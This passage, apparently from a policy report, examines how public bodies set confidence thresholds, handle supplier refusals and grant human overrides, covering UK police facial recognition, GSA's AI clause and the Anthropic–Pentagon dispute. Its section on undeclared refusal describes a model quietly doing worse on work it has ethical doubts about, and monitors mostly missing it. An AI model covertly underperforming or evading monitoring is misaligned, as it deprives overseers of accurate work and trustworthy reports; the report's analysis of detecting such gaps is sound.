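Reviewers are better at some cases than others, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. A former accountant, for example, may be excellent at self-employed income and no better than the system at anything else. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to decide which cases to delegate, using both the right answers and records of how people decided similar cases. Madras and colleagues introduced the term in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed the theory further in 2020.

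If q is the probability that the reviewer would be right in this particular case, handing it over costs R + (1 − q) × E. That is cheaper than letting the system decide when

q − p > R/E.

If a review costs £40 and an error costs £500, a case should go to a reviewer only when the reviewer's chance of being right is more than 8 percentage points higher than the system's. If reviewers are right 96% of the time in every case, this again gives a cut-off of 0.88. If their accuracy varies, that cut-off can send too many or too few cases to review. For example, a self-employed applicant's case should go to the reviewer if the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 99%, even though the system's accuracy is above 0.88. A claim with a complicated housing history should stay with the system if the system is right 80% of the time and the reviewer only 82%.

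That last result is uncomfortable because the system would decide alone even though it gets such cases wrong one time in five. It follows from the expected costs, which are £100 if the system decides and £130 if the reviewer does. But an applicant may have a legal right to a human decision, or may need someone who can phone to ask about the gap in the tenancy record. If a reviewer can collect new information, q should account for that, and estimates based on paper files will be too low.

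The method also needs data that an office rarely has. The office can observe how reviewers perform only on the cases the system passes to them. If the system decides all the housing cases itself, nobody finds out whether the reviewers have become better at them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats this feedback as delayed and selective. The random sample of automatic decisions that the office already reviews would help, provided reviewers decide those cases without seeing the system's answer. An office that buys a finished model doesn't have to retrain it, because later methods learn only the rule for handing over cases and leave the model unchanged.

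Neither approach guarantees that errors fall evenly on different groups. Suppose applicants from two groups get scores of 0.90, but the system is right for 92% of one group and 82% of the other. Letting it act alone costs £40 per case in the first group and £90 in the second, so the second group's cases should have gone to a person. Madras and colleagues designed their method to also account for reviewers' bias, since sending a group's cases to people prejudiced against it wouldn't help.

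An office that discovers such a gap can set a stricter cut-off for that group, but this may itself break discrimination law if the groups differ by race or sex. It can instead set a stricter cut-off for everyone and accept the consequences, or buy a better model. British police chiefs faced this choice in 2024.

### Police facial recognition in the UK

Facial recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and officers see only the pairs that score above a match threshold. A higher threshold therefore sends fewer cases to a person, unlike in the benefits office, where it sends more. For pairs below the threshold, the software in effect decides alone that there is no match. The score isn't a probability, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person.

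Forces use the software in two ways. In a retrospective search, they compare a still image, such as one from a security camera, with stored photographs. In live use, cameras scan passers-by and the software alerts officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist.

**Retrospective searches.** Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million photographs taken in custody, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. The National Physical Laboratory ran that test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The threshold matters when the person isn't in the database, because without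 one the search still returns the nearest lookalikes.

| Group | Searches giving a false match at 0.8 | Searches finding the right person at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The false match rate was highest for Black women, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared for everyone, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches overall.

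Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold but restored the old one a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey revealed this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents. The documents acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At today's volume, that would be a drop from 14,000 such searches a month to 3,500.

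Nobody appears to have published the share of the lost matches that were correct, so it is hard to tell how many good leads were lost under the stricter setting. Some of the lost matches must have been false. But the laboratory's photographs were generally of good quality and showed the whole face, whereas a blurred image from a security camera would probably score lower even when it shows the right person. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the return to the old threshold as a way to protect the public from dangerous people, and said that forces had reissued training on the existing safeguards.

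The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The *Summary* puts the share of true matches returned at the police setting above 99%, which implies a threshold below 0.9. The people who might have objected learned of the bias late. Ministers first knew of it in October 2024, according to a written answer published by Parallel Parliament. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only in late November 2025.

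The government's defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match isn't evidence. Human checks also can't make the burden equal if the software keeps flagging more innocent Black women than innocent white men.

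A better product could reduce the bias without losing as many leads. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says the upgrades greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has instead bought a different algorithm. It expected to bring this into use in 2026, but its November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), says forces will adopt it from 2027.

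**Live cameras** have a much better record. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that at a threshold of 0.6, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The other 10 were false alerts, among more than three million faces. Eight of the 10 involved Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant in so small a sample, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

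That view depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If 40% were Black and errors were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. At 50%, it would happen about 5% of the time. A watchlist with many Black faces could also raise their share of false alerts, so the figures don't prove that the software is biased, but the small sample isn't enough reason to dismiss the question. The force later reported just one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* pointed out that the force had not released the full evaluation.

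Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office branch that looks for people subject to deportation, sets its threshold more openly. Under *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, the senior official responsible has endorsed a standard of at most one false alert per 1,000 people scanned. Within that limit, staff must find as many people on the watchlist as they can. The policy keeps the threshold at 0.64 because the laboratory's earlier tests of the software found no false matches at that level. The office also publishes the threshold for each deployment. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists a threshold of 0.64, 2,038 faces and no alerts over three days at the port of Holyhead. In October 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported rules with accuracy thresholds, so the figure may have changed.

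The one-in-1,000 limit matches national police guidance, but it is very loose. The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate was about one in 300,000. At one in 1,000, its cameras would have produced some 3,000 false alerts in the year instead of 10, and false alerts would have outnumbered correct ones.

The false alert rate depends on the size of the watchlist as well as the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another live system, which scores faces on a different scale. At a threshold of 55, it gave one false alert per 57,000 people with 1,800 faces on the watchlist and one per 5,700 with 18,000. The rate rises roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so with 180,000 faces it would be about one in 570, which breaches the guidance even though the threshold is unchanged.

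The same test found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55, but only three volunteers had false alerts at that setting, even with the watchlist expanded to 180,000 faces. None of the three was white, but three people are too few to show either bias or its absence. At 50, with 18,000 faces on the list, the difference was significant, and the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people.

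### A rule without a number

US weapons policy sets no confidence level. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. These weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their commander and operator intend. If they can't, they must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

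This rule hands control to a person when the system reaches a boundary that people set beforehand. A clock and a position fix are easier to test than calibration, and an enemy can't extend a time limit by disguising a target. The rule also has a safe default, because the system must end the attack if the operator can't be reached. Many civilian contracts don't specify what the system must do in that case.

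The clause's weakness is that it sets no limit on uncertainty inside the boundary. A weapon operating in the right place and on time satisfies it with 60% confidence in its target identification. Other parts of the directive require testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase gives no figure either. The benefits office could write a similar rule, under which the system decides only claims with a complete file, from one household, within ten days, and passes the rest to a person. This would catch some unfamiliar cases that a confidence score misses, such as a new disability payment, but not the foster carers, whose files look complete.

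CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. That deadline passed in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending that summer, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that can be confirmed.

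CSIS wants the new version to treat all the software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system, because decisions increasingly happen in that software. A Senate bill from June 2026, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would write policy on autonomous weapons into law, making that policy harder for the department to change on its own.

### Who should set the cut-off

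The arithmetic also works in reverse, from a cut-off to the cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs £40 and reviewers err in 4% of cases, a cut-off of 0.88 implies that a wrong decision costs £500, and a cut-off of 0.94 implies £2,000. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore puts a price on a mistake, even if they think they are adjusting a technical setting.

The supplier knows best how the error rate changes with the threshold. But it bears neither the cost of the reviews nor the harm to applicants, so the threshold it prefers will depend on the contract. A supplier paid per automatic decision gains from a low threshold, while one liable for errors gains from handing nearly every case to a person. If nobody else chooses a threshold, the supplier's default applies, as with the face-matching software that Mulligan and Bamberger describe.

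The contracting authority is the natural candidate to set the cut-off because it knows its own cases, reviewers and budget. But much of the cost of an error falls on others. Suppose the office pays only £100 of the £500, for handling the appeal. If it counts only that £100, a review costs £44 in all and the cut-off drops to 0.56. Something like this may have happened with the Police National Database. The people in the false matches had no say, and most didn't know about the matches. The police forces felt the loss of leads at once, and their complaints prevailed after a month.

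A legislature can weigh both sides in public, but putting a score threshold in a statute would be unwise. A score of 0.6 in one product has no fixed relation to 0.8 or 55 in another, and an update or a longer watchlist can change the effect of the same threshold. A law can instead limit errors, for example by setting a maximum rate of false matches for every group at the list size in use.

It would probably work best for the legislature or a regulator to set that limit, for the authority to choose and publish a threshold that meets it on its own cases, and for the contract to bar the supplier from changing the setting. Someone needs to tighten the limit as the technology improves, or it will end up like the one-in-1,000 standard, which hardly constrains anyone. Immigration Enforcement already publishes its thresholds. Police will object that publishing a threshold helps criminals evade the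 cameras, but knowing that the setting is 0.64 doesn't help a suspect much.

Britain is moving partway towards such a division. The Home Office plans a legal code of practice for the police, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Its announcement does not specify who will choose the match threshold.

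## Refusal by the system or its supplier

A confidence threshold deals with cases the system is unsure about. A system can also decline a task that it could do well, because a rule forbids it. The rule may come from the law, the buyer or the supplier, and the official using the system often can't tell which, since a chatbot may answer "I can't help with that" in all three cases.

### Four reasons to decline

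| Why the system declines | Example from the benefits office | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It doubts the answer | Two payslips for the same month show different incomes | Anyone who can supply the missing fact |
| The law forbids the task | An official wants to rank applicants by their likely religion | The legislature |
| The buyer has barred the task | The office keeps claims from its own staff away from the system | The office |
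| The supplier's policy bars the task | The supplier forbids fraud prediction with its model | The supplier |

A system that declines because it is uncertain is abstaining, which is a matter of calibration and thresholds. The other rows of the table describe refusals. A system that refuses because of the law or the office's instructions is doing what the state wants. Only a refusal based on the supplier's own policy puts the supplier in conflict with the state, because an official with legal authority is asking for something the private firm has already decided not to provide to its customers.

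In practice, a refusal on legal grounds can become a refusal based on the supplier's policy, because somebody has to decide what the law forbids. Suppose the office wants to search applicants' public social media posts for signs of undeclared work. Its lawyers think this is legal, but the supplier's lawyers don't. If the model declines, the supplier will call that compliance with the law, and the office will call it a private policy. The contract can state in advance whose interpretation of the law applies. That would normally be the authority's, subject to the courts, though a supplier will want an exception for anything that could make it liable.

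A supplier can build its policy into a product in three places. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the American developer Anthropic and the US government, describes all three for Anthropic's language model, Claude. Training shapes how the model responds. Separate software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, whether or not anything technical prevents them. A supplier can waive a usage rule or switch off a filter for one customer, but it has to retrain the model to change trained behaviour.

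The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into such restrictions in 2025, when the general commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. An authority that buys a general commercial product also gets the restrictions designed for the public, so its acceptance test should include requests that its staff will make and that the product might refuse.

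### The federal clause that banned refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies use to buy commercial products, tried to take this discretion away from suppliers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause released on 6 March, gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the firm behind the system.

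This wording did not affect the other reasons for declining. A system could still abstain when it was unsure, and a refusal that the law requires isn't discretionary. The ban also had a large exception, because it did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights (the numbers that training produces). A supplier would have had to waive its usage policy and switch off its filters, but a model trained to decline a request could have kept declining it, even under an unrestricted licence. The exception was probably sensible, since retraining is expensive and can change other behaviour.

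The draft overrode any conflicting policy of the contractor or the developer. It also made the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance, so a reseller would have had to answer for refusals it could not stop. However, an agency and its contractor could agree to change both the licence and the ban in an individual order, even though the clause used the word "must" repeatedly.

GSA had planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule quickly. Within three weeks it postponed that step and extended the comment period to 3 April, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. On 17 June it published a new draft, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described as a substantial revision after resistance from industry. The new draft covered only large language models, so it would not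 cover a conventional scoring system. It also narrowed the government's licence, which the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed.

GSA also seems to have dropped the ban on refusals. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text in detail, including its terms on suspension, testing, notice of changes and costs, and mentions no such ban. GSA issued the text as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulation that needs no formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier.

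The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This override matters less than it did in March. A usage policy that forbids some kind of surveillance conflicts with a licence for any lawful purpose, but it may not conflict with a narrower licence. If it doesn't, the supplier's restriction stands unless the agency negotiates its removal.

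The duty to acknowledge uncertainty survived every round, but in weaker form. The March version required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system was truthful and acknowledged uncertainty. The final clause, as Will quotes it, requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, then adds "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, that last requirement applies to the contractor. GSA presumably meant the model, but it is unclear whether a supplier that made reasonable efforts has breached the clause if its model still sounds certain. The duty also does not require the system to stop, since a model that notes a conflict between two records has acknowledged uncertainty even if it then recommends a denial.

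### Anthropic and the Pentagon

GSA released its March draft a week after a dispute over the same issue had escalated at the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

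The court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce those restrictions technically and could not see the department's prompts. The department had granted the firm a top secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

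Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged drafts by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

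Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a firm out of sensitive defence purchases, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the Act applies to firms essential to national security.

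Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the firm, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

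The department's formal reasons are in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" through its terms, had claimed an approval role in operations and had turned hostile in the press. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. In the litigation, the department offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after deployment, and Lin treated that as a concession. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which weakened the memo's case.

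Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Lin suspended the measures in late March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it targets covert acts and does not cover a firm that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She did not question the department's freedom to buy from someone else.

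The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the department considered authorised. The court concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and was not retaliation for its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

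Under that ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies are free to use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court's full bench to rehear the case, which was ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the judges to agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the September ruling for basing key parts of its interpretation on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

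Much less is public about what other developers accepted. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order implies that the contract contains the "any lawful use" term. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. If the layer is software that can block a request, OpenAI may have more practical power to refuse than Anthropic had, since Anthropic's restrictions did not block any requests.

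### The argument for "any lawful use"

The position of the Pentagon and its supporters comes down to three premises:

1. Elected officials, under the supervision of the courts, decide what the government may do.
2. A supplier that bars a lawful use takes over part of that decision without answering to voters.
3. Armed forces have to be able to rely on their tools, and they can't rely on one that may decline a task.

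A contract should therefore allow every lawful use. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the core of this argument in April when he wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

Hardly anyone disputes that governments should decide what is lawful, but in practice an agency's own lawyers judge first. A court judges later if someone affected finds out and sues, which may never happen with a secret programme. In that case, "any lawful use" means any use the agency's lawyers have approved.

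The law can also lag behind what a system makes possible. Suppose a police force lawfully stores the readings from its number plate cameras, and an analyst needs two hours to reconstruct one driver's movements over a month. Doing this for 300,000 drivers would take more than 300 analysts a year. No legislature has forbidden it, because no force had the staff to do it. A language model with access to the same records might do it in a weekend. It would be odd to treat the lack of a ban as a democratic decision to allow the practice.

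A defender of the Pentagon can reply that the remedy is a new law, and that a firm which fills the gap itself substitutes its own values. This objection is a serious one because some suppliers will have unattractive values. For example, a developer whose owner dislikes labour inspectors could bar its model from workplace safety cases. Readers who approve of Anthropic's restrictions would probably object to that one, but a contract can't simply say that suppliers may set limits when the limits are good.

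But both firms would only be declining to sell something, and an authority can turn them down. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) nonetheless accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business." He objects to a supplier that stays, becomes critical to a mission and keeps control over lawful uses.

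That complaint depends on how easily the buyer can switch. Hegseth had other vendors, which makes it hard to see Anthropic's terms as usurping his authority. But he allowed six months to remove Claude, so switching took some effort. A buyer is most vulnerable when a supplier adds a restriction after the system is in daily use. The buyer can prevent this by requiring bidders to list their restrictions in the tender and forbidding new ones for the length of the contract.

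Calling the restrictions a "veto" also confuses two powers. A veto stops one output from taking effect, whereas Anthropic's terms excluded two kinds of task in advance, and the company had no means of stopping a particular operation. The nearest thing to a veto in the record is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If they did propose that, the Pentagon was right to reject it, because no commander should have to phone a supplier during an attack. A fixed exclusion is easier to manage because the commander knows about it beforehand and can plan to use something else.

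The premise about reliability is therefore strongest against unexpected refusals. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An "any lawful use" term does little about unknown restrictions, because it removes the restrictions a supplier has written down, which the buyer could already read.

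### A lawful task that the model does badly

Suppose a tribunal rules that the benefits office has misread a regulation for five years, and the office must recalculate payments for 2,000 people. The office wants to use a language model to do this. The task is plainly lawful, but in the supplier's tests the model gets such calculations right only 80% of the time, so about 400 people would get the wrong amount.

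The supplier could have the model abstain whenever it is unsure. Even GSA's March draft allowed that, but it works only if the model can detect its own mistakes. The supplier could instead forbid the task in its usage policy. The March draft would have overridden that as a discretionary policy, although both measures respond to the same 20% error rate in the tests. Or the supplier could say nothing and let the office go ahead, which fully respects the licence but is the worst outcome for the claimants.

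Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was of this kind. US policy permits such weapons under conditions, so the use can be lawful, but he argued that Claude wasn't good enough for it. The Pentagon and the developer each have information about this that the other lacks. The Pentagon knows its missions far better than a software firm does, and it tests each Claude model before deployment with prompts that imitate real tasks. But a buyer's test covers only the situations that the buyer thought of, and the developer has seen how the model fails in training and with other customers.

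A contract can use both without giving the supplier the final decision. The supplier would declare a task unsupported and give the authority the test results behind that judgement. To go ahead anyway, the authority would need written approval from a named senior official, and the supplier would not be liable for errors in that task. The parties could also agree on an error rate at which the supplier must support the task. In the benefits office, the manager would have to approve the task in writing despite 400 expected mistakes, and would probably have people check the calculations.

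This arrangement would suit the weapons restriction better than the surveillance one. A restriction based on unreliability should lapse as models improve, and they are improving fast. But Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance becomes stronger as the model gets better at it. Anthropic also worried that Claude would collect too much, which better models might fix, but no test result can settle the main disagreement. Either the legislature decides what surveillance to allow, or the buyer and the supplier stop doing business.

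### Refusal that nobody declares

All of this assumes that the buyer can see a refusal, but a model might do worse work on some kinds of task without any sign of it in the output. Suppose the benefits office uses a model to look for undeclared income. The model catches 90% of cases when the office describes the work as a routine review, but only 84% when the office describes the same work as a fraud investigation, and nothing in the model's reports shows the drop.

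The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it resembles refusal more than inability. Some tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

The possibility of such a gap weakens an argument that helped Anthropic in California. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, and the government never explained why those tests would miss a hidden restriction. They could miss one because a model that performs below its ability on one kind of task looks like a model that is bad at that task. But this is no reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded, as Lin noted, that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box"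 model. Katsas wrote about deliberate manipulation, but a gap like this could also arise in training without anyone intending it, and a supplier can't disclose a restriction it doesn't know about.

Banning refusals might make matters worse. A supplier that loses money whenever its model openly declines a task has a reason to train the model not to do so, and the model may then do the task poorly instead. This is speculation, but an authority should at least avoid penalising a system for reporting that it has declined.

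It would be better to require suppliers to declare refusals. Before signing, the supplier would list every task that its policy bars and say whether each restriction comes from the usage policy, a filter or the model's training. In use, the system would have to notify the official when it declines all or part of a task, state which of the four reasons applies, and log the event. The office could then count refusals and challenge the ones it disagrees with. A supplier that later discovered an undeclared pattern of refusals would have to report it to every customer.

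The declaration covers only what the system or its supplier reports, so the authority also needs its own test, in which it gives the system the same work under different descriptions and compares the results. The benefits office might take files in which reviewers have already found undeclared income and label them "routine review" in one run and "fraud investigation" in the next. If the system does worse under one label, the supplier has to explain why.

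Such tests need to be large. A tester needs about 490 such files under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 84% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the files are independent. Using the same files in both runs would reduce the number somewhat. Few local offices could prepare that many for each sensitive kind of task, but a central buyer such as GSA could do it once and share the results with every agency that uses the model.

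## The right to veto or override a single decision

When a system neither abstains nor refuses, an official may want to veto or override its output. Suppose the benefits system recommends denying a claim because the applicant's bank statement shows a payment of £2,000. A reviewer who learns that the money was an insurance payout for a burst pipe can veto the denial, which leaves the claim undecided, or override it and award the benefit.

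When a decision needs prior approval, nothing happens until a person agrees. This differs from a veto only when nobody acts. If the reviewer is ill for two weeks, a denial subject to a veto goes out anyway, while one that needs approval stays in the queue.

An appeal happens after the decision, and only if the affected person notices the mistake and asks for a review. Suppose a benefits system decides 8,500 claims a month without human review and gets 330 wrong, including 165 wrongful denials. If one in five of the wrongly denied applicants appeals, a person will review 33 of those denials, leaving 132 unreviewed.

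### What the rules grant

The European Union regulates AI systems through its AI Act, and automated decisions about people through the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025. Canada has a directive on automated decisions for federal departments, and California has rules for businesses.

| Rule | Who can use the power | Over which decisions | When | Who has the duty |
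|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The person who oversees the system | Any output of a high-risk system | Before or after it takes effect | The provider builds the means; the public body assigns the person |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people, separately | Matches from remote biometric identification | Before anyone acts on the match | The provider and the public body |
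| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | A federal official | Administrative decisions with high or very high impact | Before the decision | The department |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The affected person, who can ask for a human | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards | The public body |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The affected person, who can ask for a human | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards | The public body |
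| California's rules | The consumer | Significant decisions by businesses | Mostly afterwards | The business |

Under Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider, the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, must build in this ability. The next item in Article 14(4) covers a stop button for the whole system. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the public body must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

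Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act does not require a system to hold its output until a person has reviewed it. A supplier whose system posts every letter automatically could argue that it complies as long as a reviewer can reverse the output afterwards. An office that wants someone to read each letter before it is posted should put that in the contract.

Article 14(5) is stricter and requires prior approval. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the public body may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are the main public uses of the technology.

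How much a second checker adds depends on how independent the two checkers are. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes two methods in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One person can review the other's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing the other's view. If each checker misses 10% of false face matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second checker can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, or if the two faces look alike, the share that both miss could be much closer to 10%.

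These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include benefits and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. A system already in use on those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the AI Act requires an override, and the contract may be the only thing requiring one until then.

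**Canada** bases the human involvement required in automated decisions on a risk score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that departments fill in, with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision.

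The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the dividing line between Levels II and III but added that people can override the system at every level. It also had departments record overrides and use them to find problems. In the current version, the extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level. The numbering differs from the draft's, so anyone copying a clause into a tender should use the adopted text.

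A department can sometimes move a system from Level III to Level II by scoring well on the part of the questionnaire about measures that reduce risk. If it earns at least 80% of the available points on these 41 questions, the system's risk score falls by 15%. Suppose the benefits system scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. The reduction brings it to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, and it may issue denials by itself. Some reduction is reasonable, because the measures include audit trails and a process for challenging decisions, but an audit trail doesn't stop a wrong denial from going out. Departments must also pick the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer, so not knowing about a risk lowers the score.

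The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Its duties fall on the senior official in charge of the programme. A supplier has to build an override only if the department makes that a condition of the contract.

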